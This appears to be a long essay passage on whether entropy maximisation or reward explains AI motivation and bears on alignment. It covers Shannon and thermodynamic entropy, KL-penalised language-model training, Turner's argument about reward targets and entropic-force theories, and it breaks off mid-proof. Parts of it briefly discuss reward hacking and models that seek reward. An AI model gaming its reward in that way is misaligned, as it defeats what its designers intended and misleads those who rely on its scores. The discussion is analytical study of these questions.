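# Entropy maximisation as a basis for AI motivation and value alignment

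## What entropy, constraint and motivation mean here

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually explain a system's behaviour by its reward, the score its designers trained it to raise. On this view, to want something is to act so as to get more reward. A smaller group of physicists, neuroscientists and philosophers explains motivation differently. They hold that an agent, whether a machine or an animal, acts because it tends to keep its possible futures varied, within limits, and that reward is at most a means of remaining able to do so. They use entropy to measure this variety.

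The answer bears on AI alignment, the effort to make powerful AI systems conform to human values. In *On the possibility of deep alignment*, the philosopher Alex Kiefer (2025) argued that only living systems use entropy to generate their own actions. If that is right, AI systems on ordinary digital computers have no motives, so there is nothing in them to align with human motives. Judging the argument requires care because several of its terms have more than one sense, and entropy is the most troublesome.

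### Two kinds of entropy

Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, looked for a number that would express how uncertain the outcome of a choice is when one knows only the probabilities. The number had to change smoothly as the probabilities change. Among equally likely outcomes, it had to grow with their number. And if someone splits one choice into two successive ones, the total had to stay the same, with the second choice counting only as often as it arises. Shannon proved that a single formula meets these conditions, apart from the choice of unit:

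H = −(p₁ log p₁ + p₂ log p₂ + … + pₙ log pₙ)

Here p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities of the n possible outcomes. Logarithms to base 2 give the answer in bits. Natural logarithms give it in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has 0.47 bits, because someone who always guesses heads will rarely be wrong, and a two-headed coin has none. A fair die has 2.58 bits. It satisfies the condition about splitting, since learning whether the roll is odd or even gives 1 bit and learning which of the three remaining faces came up gives another 1.58. If the die is loaded to show a six half the time, with the other faces equally likely, its entropy drops to 2.16 bits. For any given number of outcomes, entropy is highest when all of them are equally likely.

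The entropy formula uses only probabilities. Six ways of helping a neighbour and six ways of robbing one have the same entropy if their probabilities are the same. Shannon stated explicitly that the meaning of a message is irrelevant to the engineering problem. This is harmless in telegraphy, but it matters a good deal when someone proposes entropy as a basis for values.

Entropy also adds up over a sequence. The uncertainty about two events together equals the uncertainty about the first plus the conditional entropy of the second, which is the average uncertainty that remains about the second once the first is known. Extending this sum over a longer sequence gives path entropy, the entropy of the whole sequences of actions and states that may follow from the present.

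Thermodynamic entropy is the older notion, from the nineteenth-century physics of heat, and its definition contains no probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Information Processing and Thermodynamic Entropy* traces it to Rudolf Clausius, who defined the change in a body's entropy as the heat the body absorbs divided by its absolute temperature, summed over a reversible process. By the second law of thermodynamics, entropy cannot fall in a closed system, meaning here one cut off from its surroundings, but it can fall in part of one. When a gram of water freezes at 0 °C, it releases about 334 joules of heat and loses about 1.22 joules per kelvin of entropy. The air of a freezer at −10 °C absorbs the same heat at a lower temperature and gains about 1.27 joules per kelvin, so total entropy rises.

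*Reformulation of Classical Thermodynamics from Information Theory* (2024) uses the example of freezing water to show how the popular view of entropy as disorder causes confusion. Frigg and Werndl (2011), in *Entropy*, go further and deny that thermodynamic entropy has any intuitive interpretation as disorder or randomness.

Statistical mechanics, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, connects the two notions. A gas's temperature and pressure do not determine which of a vast number of microscopic arrangements it is in. Physicists assign a probability to each arrangement, apply Shannon's formula, and multiply by a physical constant to get the Gibbs entropy in joules per kelvin. For an ideal gas, whose molecules do not interact, the Gibbs entropy agrees with Clausius's quantity up to an additive constant, though Frigg and Werndl caution that such a match can be established only case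 by case. *What is Entropy?* (Baez, 2024) describes entropy as the information we do not know about a situation but could in principle learn. Hydrogen at room temperature and pressure has about 23 bits of this unknown information per molecule.

Where the match holds, the thermodynamic entropy of a body corresponds to the information entropy of one particular distribution, the one over the body's microscopic arrangements. Information entropy in general can belong to any distribution, such as one over dice rolls, letters or a program's next moves. The two should not be confused, because their sizes can differ enormously. A program that picks among three actions with equal probability has an entropy of 1.58 bits per choice. If the processor running it gives off 100 watts of heat into a room at 300 kelvin, it adds the equivalent of about 3.5 × 10²² bits to the room every second, and it adds about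 as much if the program always picks the first action.

Attard (2024), in *Information vs Thermodynamic Entropy*, argues that Shannon entropy differs from thermodynamic entropy and is not subject to the second law. The second point seems right for distributions over actions or messages, because no law of physics makes their spread grow, and learning on average shrinks it. Kiefer nevertheless needs a tight link between the two kinds of entropy. On Kiefer's account, the entropy that motivates an agent must be the physical variability of the agent's own hardware or body, and an entropy term in a program's objective is not enough. Anyone who argues from one kind of entropy to the other needs to explain how the two are connected in that case.

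### Maximum entropy under constraints

A constraint is anything that narrows the states or paths open to a system, such as a fixed average, a physical structure or a belief. The physicist Edwin Jaynes turned the pairing of entropy with constraints into a general method. According to Holmes, in *Jaynes and the Principle of Maximum Entropy*, Jaynes found Shannon's work in the Princeton library as a graduate student and thought it the most important by any scientist since the Dirac equation. In 1957 Jaynes proposed the principle of maximum entropy, under which one chooses the highest-entropy probability distribution that agrees with what one knows. Penfield explains in *Inference*, a set of MIT course notes, that choosing a distribution with less entropy means assuming something one does not know.

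Suppose an agent has three actions, which score 0, 1 and 2 points, and its average score must be 1.5. If the first action has probability p, the second must have probability 0.5 − 2p and the third 0.5 + p, so p can be anywhere from 0 to 0.25. At p = 0 the agent splits its choices evenly between the second and third actions, and the entropy is 0.69 nats. At p = 0.25 it never takes the second action, and the entropy is 0.56 nats. Entropy is highest, at 0.90 nats, when the three probabilities are about 0.116, 0.268 and 0.616. Without the constraint, the maximum would be 1.10 nats, with each action having probability one third.

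In the solution, each extra point of score multiplies an action's probability by the same factor, here about 2.3. Penfield solves the same kind of problem for a restaurant with meals at $1, $2 and $3 and an average bill of $1.75, and gets probabilities of 0.466, 0.318 and 0.216. Fixing the average energy of a physical system instead gives the Boltzmann distribution, in which probability falls exponentially with energy. *Investigating Notions of Entropy and Its Production in High Energy Particle Collisions* (2025) follows Jaynes in deriving it this way.

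Tightening the constraint in the three-action case squeezes out variety:

| Required average score | Probability of scoring 0 | Probability of scoring 1 | Probability of scoring 2 | Entropy (nats) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 1.10 |
| 1.5 | 0.116 | 0.268 | 0.616 | 0.90 |
| 1.9 | 0.008 | 0.084 | 0.908 | 0.33 |
| 2.0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the bottom row the agent is an ordinary reward maximiser. In the middle rows an observer could describe it either as maximising entropy under a constraint or as pursuing reward somewhat noisily, and could not tell from the probabilities alone which description is right.

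Two cautions apply to any theory of motivation built on this method. First, Jaynes offered the principle as a rule of inference about what someone with limited knowledge should believe, and Frigg and Werndl report that it is controversial even in that role. The claim that an agent *acts* according to the most spread-out distribution goes further and needs its own evidence. Second, the result depends on how one counts the options. Frigg and Werndl point out that for continuous quantities the value of Shannon's entropy changes with the choice of coordinates, and a similar problem arises with plain lists. If the zero-scoring action in the example is split into two actions, such as a step to the left and a step to the right, then with no constraint the agent scores zero half the time instead of a third of the time.

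### Agents, states and policies

Most of the theories borrow their vocabulary from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward. An agent is anything that chooses actions, such as a program, a robot or an animal. A state describes the agent's situation in enough detail that knowing the past would not improve a prediction of the future. Each action leads to a next state with certain probabilities. The states, the actions, these transition probabilities and a reward for each step make up a Markov decision process. Often an agent has access to only part of the state, and theorists call that part its observations.

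A policy, usually written π(a|s), gives the probability of each action a in each state s. The three probabilities in the example are a policy for a process with a single state. The value of a state is the total reward that the agent can expect from there onwards if it follows its policy. Since a sum over an endless future could be infinite, theorists shrink later rewards by a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1:

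V(s) = the expected value of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward at the current step, r₁ the reward at the next, and so on. If γ is 0.9, one point per step forever is worth 10 points now, and a single point ten steps away is worth 0.35.

The r in the sum need not be a reward in the everyday sense. If r is the entropy of the agent's choice at each step, V is a discounted path entropy. If the agent in the example faced the same choice for ever, its V would be 9.0 nats, or 11.0 without the constraint. In an absorbing state, which it could never leave and where it had no choices, its V would be zero. Simulations use such states to represent death, so an agent that maximises this V has a reason to stay alive even if no one rewards it for doing so.

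### Beliefs, motives and two senses of alignment

Suppose a person wants milk and believes there is some in the fridge, but opens the door and finds none. The person stops believing there is milk but still wants some, and may go to the shop. Philosophers have long distinguished beliefs from desires in roughly this way, and Kiefer restates the distinction in terms of prediction error, the gap between what an agent expects and what it senses. Motives, in Kiefer's phrase, are "driven, rather than eroded, by prediction error". Beliefs are constraints. Any physical trace can carry information if something is there to decode it, so digital machines hold knowledge easily, but a motive has to start action from within.

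The mapping of beliefs to constraints and motives to entropy is inexact because, as Kiefer concedes, specific values are constraints too. Kiefer distinguishes them from beliefs by their origin: values follow from the organism's own composition, while the world imposes beliefs from outside. Wanting milk in particular is then a constraint, and entropy supplies only the push behind it. In the three-action example, the required average of 1.5 might come from a designer's instruction or from the agent's own build, and the probabilities would be identical. The mathematics of constrained entropy therefore does not represent a constraint's origin, which is the difference that matters most to Kiefer.

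Intrinsic motivation also has a weaker and a stronger form. In *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization*, Kiefer (2025) uses the term for motivation that comes from features of the agent's architecture rather than from learned links between action and reward. A simulated agent can have this weaker form. The deep alignment paper requires the stronger form, endogenous motivation, in which the system's own physical variability generates action and no program imposes it. Kiefer argues in that paper that a simulated agent cannot be motivated in this way.

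The word "alignment" is ambiguous in a similar way. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of getting values into a machine from the normative problem of choosing them, and lists what a machine might align with: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests or values. The first two concern conduct, meaning that the agent does what I instruct or intend it to do. Kiefer uses "deep alignment" to mean agreement in motivational structure, which raises the prior question of whether the system values anything at all. Current training methods include reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's outputs shape its later behaviour. Kiefer thinks such methods have proved effective at constraining what models do, but do not guarantee anything about their underlying motivations.

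Kiefer grants that the practical aim of alignment research is to get systems actually aligned, perhaps with less concern for depth, but thinks it a mistake to consider only conduct. If a system only appears to have coherent motives, people will predict its behaviour from motives it lacks, and the predictions may fail in untested situations. This is a reasonable worry about trust, but it does not yet show that entropy is what such a system is missing.

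### Who proposed what, and where they disagree

Alexander Wissner-Gross and Cameron Freer proposed in 2013 that adaptive behaviour emerges when a system moves to maximise the entropy of its possible future paths. Neuroscientist Rubén Moreno-Bote's group proposed the maximum occupancy principle in a paper that first appeared in 2022 and was published in a journal in 2024. On this principle, agents act to maximise the entropy of their future actions and states, and reward serves only to keep them going. Two related theories are empowerment, on which agents seek variety they can control, and active inference, which combines the reduction of uncertainty with preferred outcomes. Kiefer's first paper of 2025, on intrinsic motivation, treats all of these except the reward view as variations on constrained entropy maximisation. It sets aside in a footnote the difference between thermodynamic and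 merely informational quantities, but Kiefer's second paper, on deep alignment, depends on that difference.

Reward theorists and entropy theorists share much of the mathematics but disagree about what it describes. Reward theorists can accept that agents keep their options open, because options tend to bring reward later. Entropy theorists instead treat reward as a means of keeping options open. They then have to explain how a drive towards variety could produce purposeful behaviour, and whether the purpose comes from the entropy or from the constraints. Kiefer takes reward hacking, in which a system scores highly in a way its designer did not intend, as a sign that the system has no motives of its own, while others may see it as a sign of a motive with the wrong target. People also disagree about whether the physical resources needed to store and use knowledge mark a real boundary between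 organisms and digital machines. Building an agent motivated by entropy would not settle whether people would be safe around it, or whether anyone can infer what is worth wanting from a physical tendency.

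## The view that motivation is the pursuit of reward

An engineer can use a single number to score progress on goals as different as winning at chess, keeping a room warm and delivering parcels on time. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, generalised this into the reward hypothesis, which says that whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a number that the agent receives over time. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) point out in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* that if intelligence is the computational part of the ability to achieve goals, as the AI pioneer John McCarthy held, and all goals can be expressed as maximising reward, then solving reinforcement learning would be enough to build AI.

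### One reward, many abilities

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh et al., 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, makes the different and bolder claim that intelligence and its associated abilities serve the maximisation of reward. Its example is a squirrel that acts to keep its hunger down. To do this well, the squirrel must recognise good nuts, handle them, choose where to bury them, remember where they are and mislead its rivals about their location. Perception, planning, memory and a kind of social intelligence all come from pursuing this one reward, because the squirrel's surroundings demand them. The choice of reward may hardly matter to whether such abilities develop. An agent rewarded for each round pebble it collects might need to understand tides, persuade people to help, or set up a company.

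Silver and colleagues concede that one can invent a reward to induce any behaviour, which would make their claim trivial if it meant nothing more. Their claim is that the abilities arise without anyone rewarding them specifically. Their best example is AlphaZero, a program that received +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end of the game. It learned new opening sequences in Go and how to balance influence against territory, and the same method applied to chess produced a different set of skills. AlphaZero shows that a very sparse reward can produce many abilities in a closed game with fixed rules. It is weaker evidence about squirrels, because AlphaZero's designers chose its reward, whereas the claim that a squirrel maximises satiation is an interpretation.

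The same paper briefly replies to theories on which agents minimise surprise, such as active inference. Silver and colleagues accept that this principle may produce several natural abilities, but object that it does not give an intelligence that can be directed towards many different goals, such as checkmating an opponent. This is a good objection for engineering purposes, but it has less force against a theory of what motivates animals, since wild animals act without anyone directing them.

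Their formal set-up also affects what counts as an agent's own motive, because it defines the agent as only the part that makes decisions and places the body and the reward signal in the environment. A squirrel's hunger therefore comes from outside the squirrel-agent, just as a programmer's score comes from outside a program. Anyone who objects that reward is external to a machine but internal to an animal has to draw the agent's boundary somewhere else and defend that choice.

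### Which goals a reward can express

Bowling and colleagues studied exactly when Sutton's hypothesis holds, starting with preferences and deriving the reward from them. A history is a sequence of observations and actions, and a goal is a ranking of lotteries over histories. A lottery might give one history with probability 0.3 and another with probability 0.7. They proved that a reward that depends only on the latest step, together with a discount factor that may vary from step to step, can reproduce the ranking if and only if the ranking satisfies five axioms. The first four axioms come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility.

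| Axiom | In words | What it excludes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | Of any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent | Goals that the agent cannot compare at all |
| Transitivity | An agent that prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C | Preferences that run in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing A and B with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, leaves their order unchanged | Hard limits on an average, and a liking for variety as such |
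| Continuity | If A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B | Absolute priorities, which no odds can outweigh |
| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step in front of two histories multiplies the difference in their worth by a factor from 0 to 1 that depends only on that step | Goals on which an earlier action changes which later action is better |

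Some of the exclusions matter for human values. In the first row, *indifferent* means judging two options equal, which is different from being undecided. Someone who can neither rank justice and mercy nor call them equal has no complete ranking. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) concludes that anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis must reject goals that are incomparable or incommensurable, meaning that they share no common scale.

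Other exclusions are easier to repair. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) showed that the usual kind of reward, which depends only on the latest step, cannot express some tasks. Suppose an agent passes through two rooms and must go left in one and right in the other, in either order. The correct move in the second room depends on the move in the first, which such a reward cannot take into account unless the state includes a record of the first move.

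Hard limits fit this view less easily. Suppose a taxi must be as fast as possible while keeping its average risk below a ceiling. A slow route within the ceiling then beats a fast route above it. But if the taxi takes a very safe route on half its trips, it may be able to take the fast route on the other half and still keep its average risk below the ceiling. The fast route then beats the slow one, so mixing the same safe route into both options has reversed the preference. Bowling and colleagues construct an abstract case of this kind, and another in which a hard limit violates continuity.

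An agent that values variety for its own sake also breaks independence. Suppose it ranks going left and going right as equal but would rather toss a coin between them than settle on either. Independence requires the coin toss to be as good as a half-and-half mixture of right and right, which is just going right. A reward fixed in advance can make the agent indifferent between tossing the coin and going right, but it can't make the toss strictly better. So an agent that wants entropy as such is not a reward maximiser in Sutton's sense, and the two views differ in substance.

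The theorem nevertheless gives the reward view weaker support than it may seem to. It shows that if preferences have a certain form, a reward exists that matches them. It does not show that any person or animal has such preferences. In response to the well-documented irrationality of human choices, Bowling and colleagues distinguish people's goals from their behaviour in pursuing them, and presume that the goals are rational. The theorem also does not show that an agent with such preferences acts *because of* a reward.

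### Entropy inside reward-based methods

Many reinforcement learning algorithms maximise reward plus a bonus for entropy, rather than reward alone. Gottwald and Braun (2020), in *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution*, give two reasons for the bonus. It encourages the agent to explore, and it discourages overly deterministic policies, which lead to biased estimates of reward. Both reasons treat entropy as a means of obtaining reward, but the mathematics is the same as for an agent that maximises entropy and treats reward as a constraint.

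Take an agent that chooses among n actions with rewards r₁ to rₙ. We want the probabilities p₁ to pₙ that give the highest entropy H while the average reward equals some required value R. The method of Lagrange multipliers adds each constraint to the objective with an unknown weight, here λ for the average and μ for the requirement that the probabilities sum to 1:

L = H + λ(p₁r₁ + … + pₙrₙ − R) + μ(p₁ + … + pₙ − 1)

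At the maximum, a small change in any one probability makes no difference to L. Differentiating with respect to pᵢ gives

−log pᵢ − 1 + λrᵢ + μ = 0

so log pᵢ equals λrᵢ plus a constant that is the same for every action. Writing T for 1/λ, and Z for the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1, we get

pᵢ = exp(rᵢ/T) / Z

By analogy with physics, researchers call T the temperature. Now suppose the agent instead maximises

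average reward + T × H

with T fixed and positive. Apart from a constant, this is L multiplied by T, so the same derivative vanishes at the same probabilities. Since entropy is strictly concave, there is only one maximum. The agent that maximises entropy at a fixed average reward and the agent that maximises reward plus T times entropy have the same policy.

In the three-action example, with scores of 0, 1 and 2 and a required average of 1.5, the factor of about 2.3 per point corresponds to a temperature of 1/log 2.3, or about 1.2. At that temperature the policy achieves 2.58 on the combined objective, compared with 2.00 for always taking the best action and 2.32 for choosing uniformly at random. Raising the required average to 1.9 lowers the temperature to about 0.42, and the temperature falls to zero as the required average approaches 2. A required average below 1 makes the temperature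 negative, so points must count as penalties.

Over a sequence of choices, the bonus makes extra options valuable even when they lead to nothing better. If one room has a single door worth 2 points and another has two such doors, an agent with a temperature of 1.2 would give up to 0.83 points for the extra door, while a pure reward maximiser would give up nothing. In *Information, Utility & Bounded Rationality*, Ortega and Braun (2011) derive a rule for planning ahead in which the agent takes a soft average over its options at each step. They show that this becomes the standard rule of taking the best option as the temperature falls to zero.

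### The same formula in language model training

Developers of language models use a more general form of the bonus. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of texts, and a separate model learns to predict which one they prefer. Its prediction then serves as the reward for further training of the language model. To keep the model from drifting, developers subtract a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model as it stood before this stage:

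average reward − β × KL(π‖π₀)

Here π is the model in training, π₀ is the reference model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(x)/π₀(x)) over the outputs x the model produces. It is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities and grows as the model in training assigns more probability to outputs that are improbable under the reference. If the reference gives n outputs equal probability, KL is log n minus the entropy, and the objective is the one from the previous derivation with T = β.

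Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the optimum:

π*(x) = π₀(x) × exp(r(x)/β) / Z

The best policy is the reference distribution, reweighted in favour of outputs with high reward. We can prove this by substituting the definition of π* into the objective, which gives β log Z − β × KL(π‖π*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second is greatest when π equals π*. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) uses the same argument to identify this kind of training with Bayesian inference, with π₀ as the prior belief and the reward as the evidence.

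Korbak and colleagues argue from this that the method succeeds because of the penalty, not the reward. Without the penalty, the best policy would produce only the single highest-scoring text, even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly. They also point to a method that matches a target distribution and performs comparably, but is not equivalent to reinforcement learning. They show that the penalty can be included in the reward, but the resulting "reward" depends on the model's own current probabilities. As with the coin toss, it is therefore not the fixed reward of Sutton's hypothesis.

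More recent practice complicates their argument. Developers now train models to reason partly with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) reports that some recent work drops the KL penalty because researchers consider it too conservative for long chains of reasoning. So the penalty does not seem necessary. Yet models trained with verifiable rewards often give less varied answers. Their first answers improve, but the chance that at least one of many attempts succeeds can fall, sometimes below that of the original model.

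Dymetman illustrates the penalty's effect with a base model that has five possible outputs, with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25. Only the first three are correct. Without the penalty, a policy that always gives the first output scores the same as one that spreads its choices over all three correct outputs. With the penalty, the optimal policy keeps the three in their original proportions while raising their total probability from 50% to 88% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 0.25. As β approaches zero, their probabilities approach 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36. But real networks can only approximate the optimum, and a weak penalty can then favour a lopsided policy. In the example, once the penalty is weak enough, a policy that puts 88% of its weight on one answer and is correct 98% of the time scores higher than one that is close to the ideal spread but correct only 93% of the time.

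Even without an explicit penalty, training starts from the base model and learns from what that model happens to produce. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested how much this matters by rewarding models only for reproducing a particular film quotation. A model that began with about a 3.5% probability of producing the quotation learned to do so after about 40 steps without progress, but a smaller model that began at about 0.5% never did. When the reward gave partial credit for near misses, training could teach behaviour that had been almost absent, so reward can do more than select among existing habits. The paper also found that random rewards over a broad range of prompts raised the entropy of a model's outputs and degraded its abilities, so more variety does not help a language model once it has lost the constraints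 that make its text coherent.

### Where the constraint comes from

Reward and constraint can thus swap roles in the mathematics. Ortega and Braun treat reward as primary. Their agent seeks utility, but working out the best action takes resources, such as the hours an investor spends comparing savings accounts. The agent therefore stays closer to its default behaviour than it would if its resources were unlimited, and its remaining randomness reflects that limit rather than a preference for variety.

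Changing the agent's options can separate some of these readings, because the equivalence holds only while the options stay fixed. Suppose the three-action agent gains a fourth action worth 3 points. An agent that trades reward against variety at a fixed rate holds its temperature at 1.2, so it takes the new action 59% of the time and its average reward rises to 2.38. An agent that wants only *enough* reward holds its average at 1.5, which it now gets by choosing all four actions equally often. The view that reward is only a means of staying active seems closer to this second case, so entropy theorists should welcome the test.

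Kiefer's argument depends on where a constraint comes from, which no such experiment reveals. Bowling and colleagues treat preferences that belong to the agent separately from those that belong to its designer, but essentially the same theorem covers both cases. In language model training, the reference distribution comes largely from human writing, and the reward comes from human raters or from a checking program. Whether the distribution and the reward can still be the model's own motives depends on what makes a constraint an agent's own, and neither side can settle that by pointing to the formula.

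### Whether a trained system wants its reward

The main objection to the reward view comes from within alignment research. The essay *two notions of a goal target states vs success metrics* reports Alex Turner's argument that reward is not the optimization target. In the simplest training algorithms, the model produces an answer, a separate process scores it, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely in future. The score determines the update, but the model need not observe or represent the score. Reward may therefore shape what a system pursues without becoming its goal, just as a child whose parents praised her for practising the piano may grow up to love music, or to enjoy being good at something, without caring about praise.

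Reward theorists could reply that they never needed the stronger claim. Gottwald and Braun distinguish models that represent what an agent does when it reasons from models that describe its behaviour *as if* it reasoned that way. Silver and colleagues propose that we can *understand* intelligence as serving reward, which fits the weaker reading. That reading makes the hypothesis defensible, but the hypothesis then no longer explains what moves the agent, and an entropy theorist can offer an as-if description of the same behaviour.

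Other replies defend the stronger claim for some systems. *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that Gwern defended it against Turner for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms. The claim is easiest to accept for a program that predicts the reward of each possible plan and carries out the plan with the highest prediction. *two notions of a goal* separates the states an agent aims at from the measure of success that taught it to aim at them. The two can differ in a system that stops learning when its training ends, whereas people keep learning from that measure as they pursue their aims. Crouse (2025), in *Is ‘The Era of Experience’ Upon Us?*, reported that Silver and Sutton see learning from experience as the next phase of AI. If agents learn continually, the objection may need restating for them, though continual learning would not by itself make reward their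 aim.

Language models also have a concept of reward from pretraining text before reinforcement learning begins, so training could strengthen a tendency to aim at it. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* calls reward-seeking a natural hypothesis because it is a simple goal that requires no unnecessary instrumental reasoning. But the same considerations favour several similar motives. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* argues more generally that a system that seeks reward, one with a bundle of context-dependent habits and one with an almost arbitrary long-term goal could all behave in ways that training favours. A high score is therefore weak evidence of which kind of system we have, and an instance of reward hacking may reflect a desire for the score or only a habit that happened to score well.

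I think Turner's objection succeeds against anyone who infers what a system wants from the reward used to train it. The objection applies equally to entropy. An agent trained with an entropy bonus will act in more varied ways, but it doesn't necessarily want variety, just as an agent trained with reward doesn't necessarily want reward. Anyone who claims that entropy motivates an agent has to show that entropy plays a role in how the agent chooses its actions, and not only in how it was trained.

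## The view that agents seek as many futures as possible

Two theories give entropy a direct role in how an agent acts. The older one, from physics, treats the preference for keeping many futures open as a force on a system, while the newer one, from neuroscience, treats it as the rule an agent uses to choose its actions.

### A force towards open futures

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have far more tangled arrangements than straight ones. Physicists call this an entropic force. It points in the direction in which entropy rises fastest, and its strength is the temperature multiplied by the slope of the entropy. Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013), in *Causal Entropic Forces*, kept the formula but replaced the arrangements a system might have now with the paths it might follow from now on:

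F = T_c × ∇S_c(x, τ)

Here S_c is the entropy, in physical units, of all the paths that start from the present state x and last for the time horizon τ, and ∇S_c is its slope as x changes. The "causal path temperature" T_c sets the strength of the force. The force is zero if τ is zero, if the dynamics are the same at every position, or if only one path is possible because neither the system nor its surroundings involve any chance.

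In the simulations, chance came from heat, which gave the system small random kicks. The force is an average over the possible first kicks, with more weight on those that open up more varied paths later. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied it to four simple systems:

- A particle in a box moved to the centre, the point farthest from the walls.
- A cart with a pole hanging from it swung the pole up and kept it balanced, although the force acted only on the cart. From the upright position, the cart can swing the pole to any other angle with little energy.
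- A disc that stood for an animal could not fit into a tube that held a small object. It knocked a second small disc into the tube, which released the object, and then pushed the object around.
- Two discs in separate compartments each had a handle on one end of a string. They lined up and pushed their handles together, which brought an object within reach of both.

These behaviours appeared when the force was strong compared with the system's own energies, such as the energy needed to lift the pole, and when τ was longer than the system's natural timescale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

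The last two tasks imitate tests that researchers have given to chimpanzees, crows and elephants. The disc's movements resemble the animals', but a chimpanzee in such a test usually wants food and the disc does not. The released object matters only because path entropy covers everything in the system that can move. Physics Today's *Simulated entropic force shows behavior analogous to intelligence* (2013) called the models descriptive rather than explanatory and found no evidence that such a force exists. Wissner-Gross and Freer suggested that a real agent might manage without such a force by learning a model of its world, sampling possible futures from the model, and moving towards the more varied ones.

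### Kappen's objection

Kappen's *Comment* (2013) on the theory argues that in these examples the force should be zero. The entropy of a path is the sum of the entropies of its steps. At each step, the system's own dynamics determine where it will be on average, and noise spreads the outcome around that average in a bell curve. The entropy of a bell curve depends on its width, not its centre. So if the noise is equally strong everywhere, each step adds the same entropy. Path entropy is then the same from every starting point, so it has no slope and exerts no force.

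*The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022), a paper from a different research tradition, makes the same mathematical point. Once the starting state is given, random fluctuations are the only source of uncertainty about the path, and their size determines the path's entropy.

The problem can be seen in a corridor of five cells, where a walker steps left or right with equal probability and a step into an end wall bounces it back into the same cell. Every step has two equally likely outcomes, so three steps have 3 bits of entropy from any cell, and the walker has no reason to prefer the middle. Now suppose the walls are deadly. Three steps from the middle cell still have 3 bits of entropy, but three steps from an end cell have only 2, because the walker has a one-in-two chance of dying on the first step and having no further choices. Entropy now increases with distance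 from the walls.

Kappen considered and rejected this solution because Wissner-Gross and Freer describe the collisions in their simulations as elastic. Treating time as continuous does not directly help either, because the path entropy becomes infinite. One can instead measure entropy relative to a reference motion, but the original paper does not specify one. Kappen accepted that hidden variables might explain the tool and cooperation tasks, but not the box or pole tasks.

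Wissner-Gross and Freer do not appear to have published a reply. Their derivation assigns zero probability to paths that leave the permitted region, which could give the entropy a slope, but it is unclear how this fits with elastic collisions. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* (2014) instead interprets the principle as giving every available future path the same probability. If steps into the wall are unavailable, the walker has six three-step paths from the middle of the corridor and only three from an end, so a preference for the middle remains. But equal probability is an assumption about how to count futures and does not follow from the walker's random motion.

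Canessa, in *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013): Causal Entropic Forces*, separately complained that the main relations had been published a decade earlier, which is a matter of credit more than truth. Kappen's objection seems to refute the formula as written, at least for the box and the pole. The simulated systems did move as reported, so the calculations presumably gave the walls, or the counting of paths, a role that the formula does not show. Either way, a drive towards varied futures can steer an agent only if some places offer more variety than others.

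### The maximum occupancy principle

Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, proposed that agents act to occupy as much as possible of the space of future actions and states. In their theory, food and other rewards provide the energy to keep doing so. The theory also takes into account that the actions open to an agent vary from state to state and that some states allow no further action.

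An agent that follows a path of states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, taking actions a₀, a₁, a₂ and so on, receives the return

R = −Σ γᵗ ln[π(aₜ|sₜ)^α × p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)^β]

where Σ adds up the terms for every step t from zero onwards, π is the agent's policy, p gives the probability of the next state, and γ is the discount factor. Improbable actions and improbable transitions earn more. Averaging over paths turns the return into a value made of entropies:

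V(s) = the expected value of Σ γᵗ[α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the entropy of what happens after it chooses. The weight α must be positive and β cannot be negative. With α = 1 and β = 0, the agent values only the variety of its own choices. A positive β makes it also value unpredictable outcomes, so it might prefer an icy path to a dry one. Only the ratio of β to α affects the best policy, and β makes no difference in a world without chance.

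This return depends on the agent's own policy, so a fixed reward cannot express it, as with the coin toss in the discussion of Sutton's hypothesis.

### Why path entropy

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues did not simply pick entropy as their measure. They asked what any measure of occupancy should look like and proved that only entropy qualifies. Let C(p) be the occupancy an agent gains from a step of probability p. They require that

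1. the gain depends only on p;
2. less probable steps gain more;
3. C changes smoothly, with a continuous derivative;
4. the expected gain from a two-step path equals the expected gain from the first step plus the expected gain from the second.

The proof, which *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy action-state path space* (2022), an earlier version of the paper, sets out in full, is short. A step that is certain must gain nothing, because two certain steps in a row are together one certain path, so C(1) = C(1) + C(1). Next, suppose an agent goes on with probability t and otherwise reaches a dead end, and that if it goes on it has n equally likely next steps. The fourth condition then gives

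C(t/n) = C(t) + C(1/n)

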